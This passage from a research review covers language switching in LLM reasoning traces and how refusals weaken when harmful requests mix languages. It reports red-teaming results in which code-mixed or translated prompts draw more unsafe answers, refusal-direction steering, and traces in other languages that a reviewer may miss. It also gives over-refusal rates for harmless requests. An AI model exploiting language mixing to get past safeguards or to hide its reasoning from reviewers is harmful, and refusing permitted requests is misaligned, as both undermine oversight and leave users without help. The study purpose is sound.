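OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, switched to English in all five languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. Park and colleagues argue that the drift is worse in languages with less training text, but that can't fully explain this pattern. Each time a model succeeds in English during training, it becomes more likely to try English again, so small random differences early in training might decide whether it switches. Repeating the training runs would test this.

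Models can also improve a great deal without switching. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing mostly Thai, almost as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian. The researchers also trained Llama in ways that kept it writing in Ukrainian, so we can estimate how much of the Ukrainian gain depended on English. One method lowered the temperature during training, which made the model's attempts less varied. Another trained it on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems together. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems.

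| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 | 78.3 |
| Ukrainian problems, temperature 1.0 | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 | 5.6 |
| Ukrainian problems, temperature 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 | 77.5 |

At the lower temperature, Llama kept 11.8 of the 17.1 points it had gained on GSM8K but only 1.8 of the 12.0 on MATH500. English seems to matter much more on the harder problems. Some of the loss may instead come from less varied attempts, which give the model fewer chances to find better solutions in any language.

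Harder training problems can also cause the switch. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K problems, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. Adding harder problems lowered the share to 14.5%. The share also fell on Korean general-knowledge questions, which were not part of the training, from 71.6% to 23.4%.

Park and colleagues also tried a consistency reward like DeepSeek's, which kept Llama's traces in Ukrainian but reduced the accuracy gain. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) likewise reports that enforcing one language during reinforcement learning lowered performance across languages. Its model trained on German problems averaged 61.4%, compared with 55.7% for the one trained on English problems, and the paper attributes the gap partly to the German-trained model switching languages more freely. *Think Natively* (2025) tries to avoid the loss by combining a strict consistency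 reward with a second reward for traces that agree with an English trace.

### Quoting the question and thinking in English

A model can also learn to reason in English by imitation. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong and colleagues (2025) studied the s1 models, which are Qwen2.5 chat models that other researchers had trained on 1,000 English reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The original Qwen models replied in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained worked examples in English. The s1 models reasoned and answered mainly in English.

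On maths problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the reasoning traces were entirely in English. Most of the remaining sentences followed a pattern the researchers call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and then works out its meaning in English.

In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white, and the model has to find the total. In its reasoning trace, the model quotes the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, decides that その ("that") refers to the blue fibre, and adds 2 and 1 to get 3. It also considers a different Japanese wording that would have changed the meaning. Yong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons about the Japanese itself and doesn't merely translate it.

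The habit probably comes from the training traces, which often quote phrases from English questions. Quoting also explains much of the mixing within sentences, since in at least 70% of those cases the model copied the foreign words from the question without quotation marks. Russian was a partial exception, because the model more often wrote whole Russian sentences in the middle of its English reasoning.

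### English words in Chinese reasoning

Models sometimes put English words into their reasoning about a Chinese question, and quotation doesn't explain why. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Excluding formulas, 77.4% of the model's responses to Chinese prompts on MATH500 mixed Chinese and English, compared with 0.6% of its responses to English prompts. The responses to Chinese prompts averaged 7.2 switches, but only 4.3% of their tokens were in English, so most of the switches were brief.

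The researchers identified four patterns. In these translated examples, the words in italics were in English in the original.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| A phrase that is more precise or takes fewer tokens | When x = 0, the division is *undefined* |
| A technical term | There is a *Pythagorean identity* for this |
| A stock phrase for checking or concluding | *Wait a minute*, this needs another check |
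| A complete switch when the model is stuck | Perhaps it simplifies further, or *maybe I made a mistake* (and the trace continues in English) |

The first pattern was the most common. "Undefined" is a single token, while its two Chinese equivalents are two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". Complete switches occurred mainly on harder problems, which the model often failed to solve even after switching.

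To trace the origin of the mixing, Li and colleagues compared models at different stages of training.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Responses to Chinese prompts that mix languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2 |
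| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers and consistency | 27.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that rewards for correct answers are the main trigger of language mixing. The Qwen models fit this well, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero hardly mixed languages more than DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-R1 mixed them more than either despite being trained with a reward for language consistency. Li and colleagues suggest that always choosing the most likely token during decoding may explain these results. They also acknowledge that the models differ in other parts of their training.

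One study tracked language mixing in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at successive points in its reinforcement learning. The share of responses to English problems that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. Mixed responses usually scored higher than the others, which would lead training to reinforce them, but at 1,200 steps they scored lower (0.555 against 0.611). The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses at each point. It's odd that this small model mixed languages so often on English problems, since a 32-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series never did.

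### Blocking a switch or adding one

If QwQ-32B-Preview benefits from using English words when it answers Chinese prompts, blocking those words should lower its accuracy. Li and colleagues blocked every English word but left formulas alone. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points (28 problems), from 90.6% to about 85%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the block itself could disrupt the reasoning even if English has no advantage, because a model about to write "undefined" has to continue with a word to which it gave a lower probability. The researchers mention this possibility. But the block raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model does better on these problems in Chinese, perhaps because its training data included many like them in Chinese. The model therefore sometimes switches to English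 when it would do better to stay in Chinese.

The researchers had the model complete an answer with and without a language switch at a given point. They counted a switch as helpful if only the answer with it was correct, and harmful if only the answer without it was. They tested both the model's own switches and ones they forced at points where it could plausibly have continued in either language. On Gaokao Cloze, 76% of the 2,670 switches did not change whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% harmed.

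They then trained a probe, similar to the one that detects misread questions, to predict the effect of each switch from the model's activations. As the model generates a new answer, the probe is used to block switches predicted to be harmful and force ones predicted to help. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and by 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random train-test splits. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so one problem changed the score by about four points, and the average gain was less than one problem.

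Li and colleagues describe language mixing as a deliberate strategy, but their results support only the weaker conclusion that some switches help the model they tested and that software may be able to predict which ones. They also cite an earlier study of a smaller model in which mixing was associated with worse reasoning on logic puzzles.

### Which switches go with correct answers

Lin and Jurgens followed their study of 7,000 traces with a larger one in seven languages: Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba. They analysed 80,532 responses to questions about academic subjects and everyday situations. The responses came from three base models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 120 fine-tuned variants.

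They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each feature of a trace. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. A trace whose main language was English, rather than the language of the prompt, had a coefficient of 0.43:

$$e^{0.43} \approx 1.54$$

The odds of a correct answer were thus about 54% higher, but the chance of a correct answer rises by less than 54%. If a model would otherwise be right half the time, the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.54 gives a 61% chance. If it would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the chance rises to 86%. Changing language between the reasoning and the answer had a coefficient of 0.15, or an odds ratio of about 1.16, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%.

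These associations may not be causal, because the models themselves determined the language of each trace. The regression controls for differences between models, languages and questions, but not for everything that varies between responses. A model may write in English when it has interpreted a Yoruba question correctly and keep repeating the Yoruba when it hasn't. English traces would then be correct more often even if writing in English did not improve accuracy.

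The training in this study was an intervention because the researchers chose which task each variant learned. Each of the six tasks had about a million tokens of training text per language.

| Task | Training text, with Yoruba as the example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the user's language | Traces translated from English into Yoruba |
| General translation | Yoruba sentences with English translations, no reasoning |
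| Question translation | Yoruba exam questions with English translations, no reasoning |
| English reasoning | Yoruba question, English trace, Yoruba answer |
| Natural mixing | Mixed traces that a stronger model wrote unprompted |
| Artificial mixing | English traces with randomly chosen steps replaced by Yoruba |

They had too little good Yoruba text for the first and last tasks, so for Yoruba they trained only on the other four.

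General translation changed the models' switching the most. Their switches conveyed the intended meaning more accurately. The models switched less often within a trace, but more often between the question and the reasoning, and between the reasoning and the answer. The four tasks with example traces, including both kinds of mixing, had almost no effect.

In the four low-resource languages (Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba), general translation raised accuracy by 1.70 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 3.11. Because six tasks were tested, this result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. The effect was 3.3 points higher than in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay. If the two figures are comparable, accuracy in those three languages fell by about 1.6 points.

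Lin and Jurgens used a further statistical analysis to argue that better switching accounts for some of the gain. But practice in translation could also help a model understand the question, which could improve both its switching and its answers. Kang and colleagues found that misreading causes most of the gap in Swahili, so better understanding seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Two apparent conflicts with CodeMixQA

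Winata and colleagues found that reasoning traces stayed in English even when the questions were mostly in other languages, whereas Lin and Jurgens found many mixed-language traces in response to questions in a single language. Lin and Jurgens tested a larger range of models, which may explain some of the difference. The questions in CodeMixQA also contain English, which may encourage a model to reason in English.

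Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define a mixed trace. Most of the mixed traces that Lin and Jurgens found were mainly in English, and many of the switches quoted or translated the question. The robe trace would be classed as English if a researcher recorded only its main language, but as mixed if they counted every foreign phrase.

The findings also conflict on the density of switching. Denser switching in CodeMixQA's questions went with higher scores, but density had no significant effect in Lin and Jurgens's first study of reasoning traces. In their larger study, frequent switching went with slightly more wrong answers (a coefficient of −0.10).

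This result is compatible with the one for questions, because frequent switches in a trace may be a sign that the model is having trouble, as when QwQ-32B-Preview changed language because it was stuck. We can't tell from either result what would happen if someone increased or reduced the language mixing in a trace.

The larger study also found that a more even balance of languages in a trace went with correct answers. This seems to contradict the result for density, but a trace can be evenly balanced and switch only once. For two languages with shares $p$ and $1-p$, the measure of balance is

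$$M = \frac{1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The earlier sentence about buying cans has six French words and four English ones, so its balance is 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. Putting all the French words first would leave the balance unchanged but reduce the number of switches to one. A trace that interprets the question in Yoruba and then solves it in English would also switch only once.

### When the reader doesn't know the language

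Models sometimes switch to a language other than English. Lin and Jurgens found that Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to reasoning traces mainly in Chinese. In *mmPISA-bench*, Claude reasoned through parts of some Kazakh questions in Russian.

One of the Kazakh questions asks which replies in an online forum are relevant to a post about giving aspirin to a chicken. With the same prompt and settings, Claude wrote one reasoning trace mostly in Russian and another in Kazakh, and reached the same answers both times. On another Kazakh question, one trace was in English and the other in Kazakh. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the reasoning language changes between runs or whether the change affects accuracy.

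The researchers noticed the Russian only because one of them reads both Kazakh and Russian. Simple software could easily miss it because both languages use Cyrillic letters. Park and colleagues' method identifies languages by script, so it would count Russian words in a Ukrainian trace as Ukrainian.

Language switching matters to anyone who uses reasoning traces to check a model's work. A safety reviewer who reads only English may miss an important step written in Chinese. Quotations in another language are less of a problem for a bilingual reader and can even help. If a model quotes the Korean for "every hour" but explains it as "every minute", that reader can see the mistake.

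Developers can require a model to reason in a single language, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the language. When Yong and colleagues made the largest s1 model reason in the language of the question, its accuracy fell by 0.7 points in high-resource languages and 7.4 in low-resource ones. Park and colleagues suggest letting the model reason internally and write a short explanation in the user's language. The explanation would be easier to read, but it might leave out important doubts, as gpt-oss-20b's final response to the kitten problem did. To find them, a reviewer would still need the original trace and a person or reliable translation system that can read all the languages in it.

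## How refusals change when languages are mixed

In the maths tests, a garbled reply counted as wrong. Harmful requests are harder to score, because a model that misreads one and writes nonsense has given no harmful help and can look safe. Researchers therefore need to separate at least three outcomes: the model refuses the request, fulfils it, or writes something unintelligible.

### Where to count unintelligible replies

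Suppose researchers send a model 100 harmful requests in English and mixed-language versions of the same 100, with these results:

| | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 40 |
| Unintelligible | 0 | 30 |
| Fulfilled | 30 | 30 |
| Compliance, share of all requests | 30% | 30% |
| Compliance, share of intelligible replies | 30% | 43% |

Mixing the languages did not change the share of all requests that the model fulfilled. However, refusals fell from 70 to 40, and the model fulfilled 30 of the 70 mixed requests that it answered intelligibly (43%).

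The 30% is how often someone got harmful help. The 43% is a better measure of the model's safety training, but only if the requests it garbled resemble the others. If the model later learned to read mixed text better, it might refuse all 30 of those requests or fulfil them all, so its overall compliance could be anywhere between 30% and 60%. If researchers publish all three counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

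A scoring system with only two categories has to put unintelligible replies in one of them, and studies have done this in opposite ways. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a model that was scored as refusing all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, and manual inspection showed that it often hadn't engaged with the Hausa at all. In *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), software searched GPT-4o's replies to 1,001 Kazakh prompts for typical refusal phrases, found refusals in 28.2%, and counted the rest as compliance. The rest would include any garbled replies, as well as some good answers, because some of the prompts are written as if by children seeking protection.

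*AfriGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by rating safety and language quality separately and giving incoherent replies no credit for safety. Harmless control prompts also help, because a model that declines nearly everything will also have a high refusal rate on harmful requests. In *IndicSafe* (2026), one version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

### Confused replies from Tiny Aya

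In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* (2026), a volunteer team tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The team added a "confused" category for the large number of replies that were incoherent, were in the wrong language, or treated the prompt as something to translate.

About 66% of the original model's replies were genuine refusals, 30% were confused, and the remaining 4% or so were harmful. A test that checked only for harmful replies would have rated the model 96% safe, making it look much more reliable at refusing than it is. Excluding the confused replies raises the harmful share only to about 6%. But if the model had fulfilled every request that got a confused reply, its compliance rate would have been about 34%.

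The team then fine-tuned the model in English, as part of a test of how harmful training data affects its safeguards, and the share of confused replies rose to 44–45%. Scoring replies only as safe or unsafe would again have counted these as safe.

"Confused" is a broader category than "unintelligible", so some of these replies might be clear refusals in the wrong language, which should count as refusals. The team suggests that the confusion comes from the model's multilingual architecture, but results from one model can't establish that. The post also doesn't compare the mixed prompts with the same prompts entirely in Hindi or Romanian, so the model may simply have trouble with those languages. The team calls the work ongoing and seems to have published only the blog post, so these figures are provisional.

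### Telling switching from a weak language

To measure the effect of switching, researchers need the same requests in English only, in the other language only, and in a mixture. These invented compliance rates, as shares of intelligible replies, show why:

| | English only | Other language only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Model B | 5% | 8% | 20% |

Both models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the languages are mixed than when the request is entirely in English. Model A's safeguards are weak in the other language, and the English words in a mixed request probably help it detect the harm. Model B refuses well in either language alone and is less reliable only when they are mixed. The results for requests entirely in the other language (middle column) distinguish the two models.

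*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2025) found that mixed-language requests drew more unsafe replies than English ones from the models of that time. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 190 harmful requests in English with eight mixed versions of each, using English and two other high-resource languages. It scored refusal and unsafe compliance separately. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the eight mixed versions.

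| Model | Refused, English (%) | Unsafe, English (%) | Unsafe, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 3.2 | 3.7–11.6 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4 | 2.1 | 3.7–10.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0–1.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 11.6–25.3 |

Three of the models gave more unsafe replies to every mixed version than to the English one, though in some cases the difference was a single request. GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed. It refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in every version, so a model's safeguards can hold up well under this kind of mixing.

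Zhou and colleagues don't report results for requests entirely in another language, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations in the invented example. They also started with 300 requests and kept only those whose mixed versions all passed automatic checks, including a check that the meaning was preserved. Only three of the twenty chemical and biological requests remained, so the results provide very little evidence about that kind of harm.

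Misunderstanding seems to be a smaller problem for Gemini than for Tiny Aya. In the version with Gemini's highest unsafe rate, the model refused 84.7% of the requests and gave unsafe help on 11.6%, which leaves only a few percent in neither category unless many replies received both labels. But when the researchers separately asked Gemini what each prompt was requesting, it fully identified the content of only 70.4% of the prompts. A model may be able to recognise and refuse a harmful request without working out every detail.

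### How far to trust the judges

In most of these studies, another language model decides whether each reply is a refusal or harmful. Zhou and colleagues checked their two judge models against human labels on 185 replies. The judges matched the human labels on refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on unsafe compliance in 178 and 177.

The main judge and the humans agreed on unsafe compliance about 96% of the time, but unsafe replies were rare, so the few mistakes matter more than that figure suggests. In this sample, the main judge marked 20 replies as unsafe, and the humans disagreed about six of them. It missed only one reply that the humans considered unsafe. The two judges gave similar estimates of the differences between versions, and these are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

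Judges can be less accurate in some languages than in others, which could make results appear to differ between languages when they don't. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that human checks are still necessary, especially for subtle harms.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that the usual success rate for attacks combines several causes of failure. Even if every response were judged correctly, we could not tell from that rate alone why a model failed.

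### Changing only the answer language

A user can also write a request in English and ask for the answer in another language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) isolated the effect of the answer language in models that can open web pages. The request was always in English, and the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The model had to answer either in English or in the language of the page.

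In four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1), the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the answer had to be in English to 57.4% when it had to be in the language of the page they were given. The pages contained harmful material, which probably explains much of the high rate even in English, so these figures don't apply to ordinary chat.

The increase averaged 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 for Igbo and Swahili, which could easily be due to chance. The Igbo and Swahili average is small partly because GPT-4.1's rate in Swahili fell by 21.7 points, while the other three models' rates rose. Of the answers that became harmful, 52% had been refusals when the model had to answer in English.

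The rise is unlikely to come only from the judge being stricter with non-English text. When Nawal and colleagues translated the answers into English and had the judge score them again, the rate still rose, from 50.3% to 56.3%. However, they compared only cases in which the model opened the page under both instructions. The model received the answer-language instruction before deciding whether to open the page, so the instruction could have influenced which cases they compared.

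They also sorted samples of the answers that the judge had called non-harmful, this time into four categories. The table covers answers in the page's language and gives percentages of each sample.

| Models and answer language | Refused | Declined because of the language | No usable answer | Harmful on second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Small open models, Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
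| Closed models, Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Closed models, Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Only a quarter of the small models' (3 to 14 billion parameters) non-harmful Swahili answers were refusals, while most of the closed models' were. A language model sorted the answers without a human check, and the boundary between categories is uncertain because a vague answer can be a deliberate way to withhold help. In Chinese and Hindi together, 51.5% of the small models' non-harmful answers fell into the two middle categories, but this drops to 34.5% if vague answers don't count as failures.

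The same problem affected an experiment in which the researchers translated the request and left the page in English. The small models' rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% for English requests to 52.7% for requests in four low-resource languages, which looks like an improvement. But refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Leaving out the unusable answers gives

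$$\frac{64.3}{100 - 8.2} \approx 70\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{52.7}{100 - 22.0} \approx 68\%$$

so the improvement almost disappears. The closed models, which understand these languages better, gave more harmful answers when the request was in one of them (60.7%, compared with 46.5% in English).

One measure, whether the model opened the page, can be read from a log and needs no judge. Across ten models, the model opened the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. In one low-resource language, the four closed models were worse than in English at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests, the same as in English, but for 73.3% of harmful ones, up from 39.1%. However, a model can still refuse after reading the page.

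### Harm without an attacker

Weaker safeguards can also hurt people who normally mix languages when they write, such as someone who describes a mental-health crisis in a mixture of English and Urdu.

Refusal and compliance rates are of little use for messages like these. The user may not be asking for anything harmful, and refusing to talk could itself do damage. A model can also give a fluent, friendly reply that misses the sign of risk, and a test for harmful content would pass that reply. Evaluators have to check whether the model noticed the risk and responded to it.

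Mixing languages may not be the only reason a model misses signs of risk. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how models handle mental-health crises, found that they systematically struggle with indirect or ambiguous signs of risk. Evaluators therefore need to test an English version of each mixed message to see how much of the failure remains without the mixing.

Models also have trouble recognising harm when asked to classify mixed-language text. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), which mixes English with Indian languages written in Latin letters, most models scored below 50% at detecting toxic content.

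Filters that screen prompts can also miss unsafe ones when languages are mixed. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected prompts for image generators from participants in the Global South, some of whom mixed languages. The researchers ran a safety filter called ShieldGemma on the original prompts and on English translations. It flagged 2.13% of the prompts in English but not in their mixed form. The filter rated over 90% of prompts as safe in either form, so it flagged fewer than 10% in English, and it did not flag more than a fifth of those in mixed form. Some of the English flags could be mistakes by the filter or the translation software.

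### What developers publish

A limited search found no system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) that gives refusal rates for mixed-language requests. Developers may have run such tests without publishing the results, or the search may have missed a card that includes them.

The single-turn safety tests in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* were in English only. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* includes an initial evaluation in several languages. But a model that refuses reliably in English and in Hindi could still fail when a user mixes the two, as Model B did in the invented example.

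*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises evaluators to account for code-switching when testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. It also advises them not to rely only on prompts in a single language or on one overall score, and to validate machine judges separately for each language. In a joint government exercise that it describes, machine judges and human experts differed most in Japanese and Telugu.

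A commercial product often has separate classifiers that screen requests and replies, so an unsafe reply could mean that the model failed, that a classifier failed, or both. Most of the experiments above don't distinguish between these cases. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which contains no new test results, recommends testing the model and the finished product separately so that developers know which one to repair.

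## Why safety training transfers unevenly, and how it is repaired

A model might fulfil a harmful request in Tajik because its developers never trained it to refuse in Tajik. It might also fail to recognise the request as harmful, or recognise it too weakly to trigger a refusal. These causes often occur together, because a model with little safety training in a language has usually seen little text of any kind in it, but they call for different repairs. Examples of refusals in Tajik would help with missing training, translating the request would help with poor recognition, and a weakly triggered refusal mechanism might only need strengthening.

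### Models trained mostly on English refusals

If missing training alone explained the uneven transfer, every model should do worse on harmful requests in languages other than English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared 200 harmful English requests with translated variants in up to 60 languages, and also measured how often each model refused harmless requests with similar wording.

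| Model | Harmful answers, original English (%) | Harmful answers, translated (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |

Olmo's results fit the explanation very well, while Llama's are the opposite of what it predicts. Llama's result may come from how the test was done, since the translated variants also changed some details of each request, and an unintelligible reply in a language Llama writes badly would not count as harmful. Qwen3.5 shows that a model can have a low rate of harmful replies in many languages without refusing many harmless requests. GPT-OSS has an equally low rate but refuses almost a third of the harmless requests.

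Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on English, Urdu written in Latin letters, and mixtures of the two. The models were worse at detecting risk in the mixed and transliterated messages, especially when someone expressed a passive wish to be dead. Models with instruction tuning or reasoning ability held up better, and Jamil and Rafi conclude that the failures come from gaps in alignment rather than an inherent limit. That is plausible, but these models may also just be better at reading Urdu in Latin letters.

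### The refusal direction

To look for the refusal mechanism, researchers average a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result is called a refusal direction. It resembles the language vectors that Lopo and colleagues used to move a model from English to Indonesian, except that shifting activations along it makes the model more likely to refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single such direction largely controls refusal.

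A year later, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues claimed that the direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. A direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests affected refusals in all 14 languages they tested. Only one of the 14, Yoruba, had very few resources, and the model already refused much less in that language. If the finding held for every language, a repair made in English might carry over to all the others.

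In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table also shows the effect of strengthening the English refusal direction while the model read requests in these three languages. The resource class runs from 0 (least text and tools) to 5.

| Language | Resource class | Not refused (%) | Not refused, English direction strengthened (%) | Separation of harmful from harmless |
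|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

Ivanova calls the percentages compliance rates, but they include every reply that the moderation tool WildGuard did not label a refusal, and some of those replies may be nonsense. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but only 16% of its replies counted as successful attacks. The share of Tajik requests that got harmful help could therefore be well below 92%. WildGuard may also misjudge replies in languages it handles poorly. Even so, refusals fell from 95.1% in English to 8.0% in Tajik, a drop far too large to dismiss.

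The last column is a silhouette score, which measures how well the model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If a harmful request is at an average distance of 6 from the other harmful requests and 10 from the harmless ones, its score is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap. In Bashkir and Tajik they overlap almost completely, which supports the explanation that the model doesn't detect the harm.

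Strengthening the refusal direction more than halved the share of Bashkir and Tajik requests that the model failed to refuse. The model can evidently refuse in these languages, which is evidence that its refusal mechanism is only weakly triggered. But pushing a model towards refusal may also make it refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell when a refusal is needed, and the separation scores suggest that it often can't.

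The two explanations are compatible if the refusal mechanism is shared across languages but receives a poor signal in some of them. The same was true of arithmetic, where shared middle layers couldn't correct an earlier misreading of the question.

### How universal the direction is

The new results show that the 2025 study's cut-off for counting a language as safety-aligned is too sharp. Belarusian doesn't meet it, yet the Belarusian direction is very similar to the English one and affects refusals in English almost as strongly. The results don't contradict the original claim, because English is the only one of these five languages that meets the cut-off.

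Ivanova scored each direction by how much intervening on it affects refusals, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 the largest possible effect. The English direction scores at least 0.8 in all four languages tested (English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik). The Belarusian direction scores 0.93 in English but only 0.13 in Bashkir, and the Bashkir direction scores 0.01 in English.

Ivanova's conclusion that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik have little or no effect in any language seems too strong for Tajik. Applying the same formula to the published rates gives the Tajik direction a score of 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. The model refused only 8% of the Tajik requests to begin with, so the direction's score of zero in Tajik is weak evidence that it has no effect there.

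The evidence therefore supports a more limited universality. The mechanism the model learned mainly in English can influence refusals in every language tested, but researchers can't reliably find it by starting from a language in which the model rarely refuses. They may also be looking in the wrong layers, since the Bashkir direction most resembles the English one in layers later than those Ivanova used for the main comparison, and the Tajik direction does so in earlier layers.

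These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages to different degrees, and was least confident in the Bashkir translations. A badly translated request may no longer be recognizably harmful.

None of these requests mixed languages. Cohere Labs' volunteer team suggests that the refusal signal may be tuned to activations resembling those for English, so a mixed request falls outside the range where it works reliably. This would explain their results with Tiny Aya, but so far they have only a preliminary experiment with a single prompt, and they say the idea needs replication.

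### What mixing does to the important words

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested open models on mixed requests in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 9% in English to 69% with mixed input, far above the rates Zhou and colleagues found in newer commercial models.

To find out why, they used attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each word of the input influenced the output. They ranked the words of each English request by influence, did the same for the mixed version, and measured how far each word moved between the two rankings. A word like "violence" might rank second in English and tenth in the mixed version.

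When a model answered a request safely in English but harmfully in mixed languages, the words that signalled harm had usually lost a lot of influence. Their influence changed much less when mixing languages didn't change the outcome. The researchers conclude that mixing languages draws the model away from these words.

This is a correlation, and two of the study's findings complicate it. In some cases the model gave harmful answers to both versions even though the alarming words ranked high in both, so a high ranking isn't enough to produce a refusal. Replacing isolated words with translations led to fewer harmful answers than fluent mixing did, so the loss of a few key words can't explain the whole effect. The model seems to need the rest of the sentence to infer the user's intent, and weaker comprehension of the sentence would probably also change how much influence each word has.

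Their repair translates the important words back into a language in which the model recognises them. It recovered roughly 80% of the safety lost to mixing. If that figure applied to the averages above, the rate of harmful answers would fall by 48 of the 60 points it had risen, to about 21%, which would still be more than twice the English rate.

This is the only repair discussed here with direct evidence on mixed-language requests. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it shouldn't reduce the model's ability at maths or anything else. Its weakness is the translation. If the translator softens a message from someone in crisis, the model is even less likely to detect the risk.

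### Refusal training in several languages

A developer can instead train the model to refuse in more languages. The simplest way is to translate harmful requests and suitable refusals into each language and train the model to imitate the refusals. Another way is preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies. Neuwinger and colleagues cite *RefusEU*, a 2026 study by Krasnodebska and colleagues, as evidence that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly.

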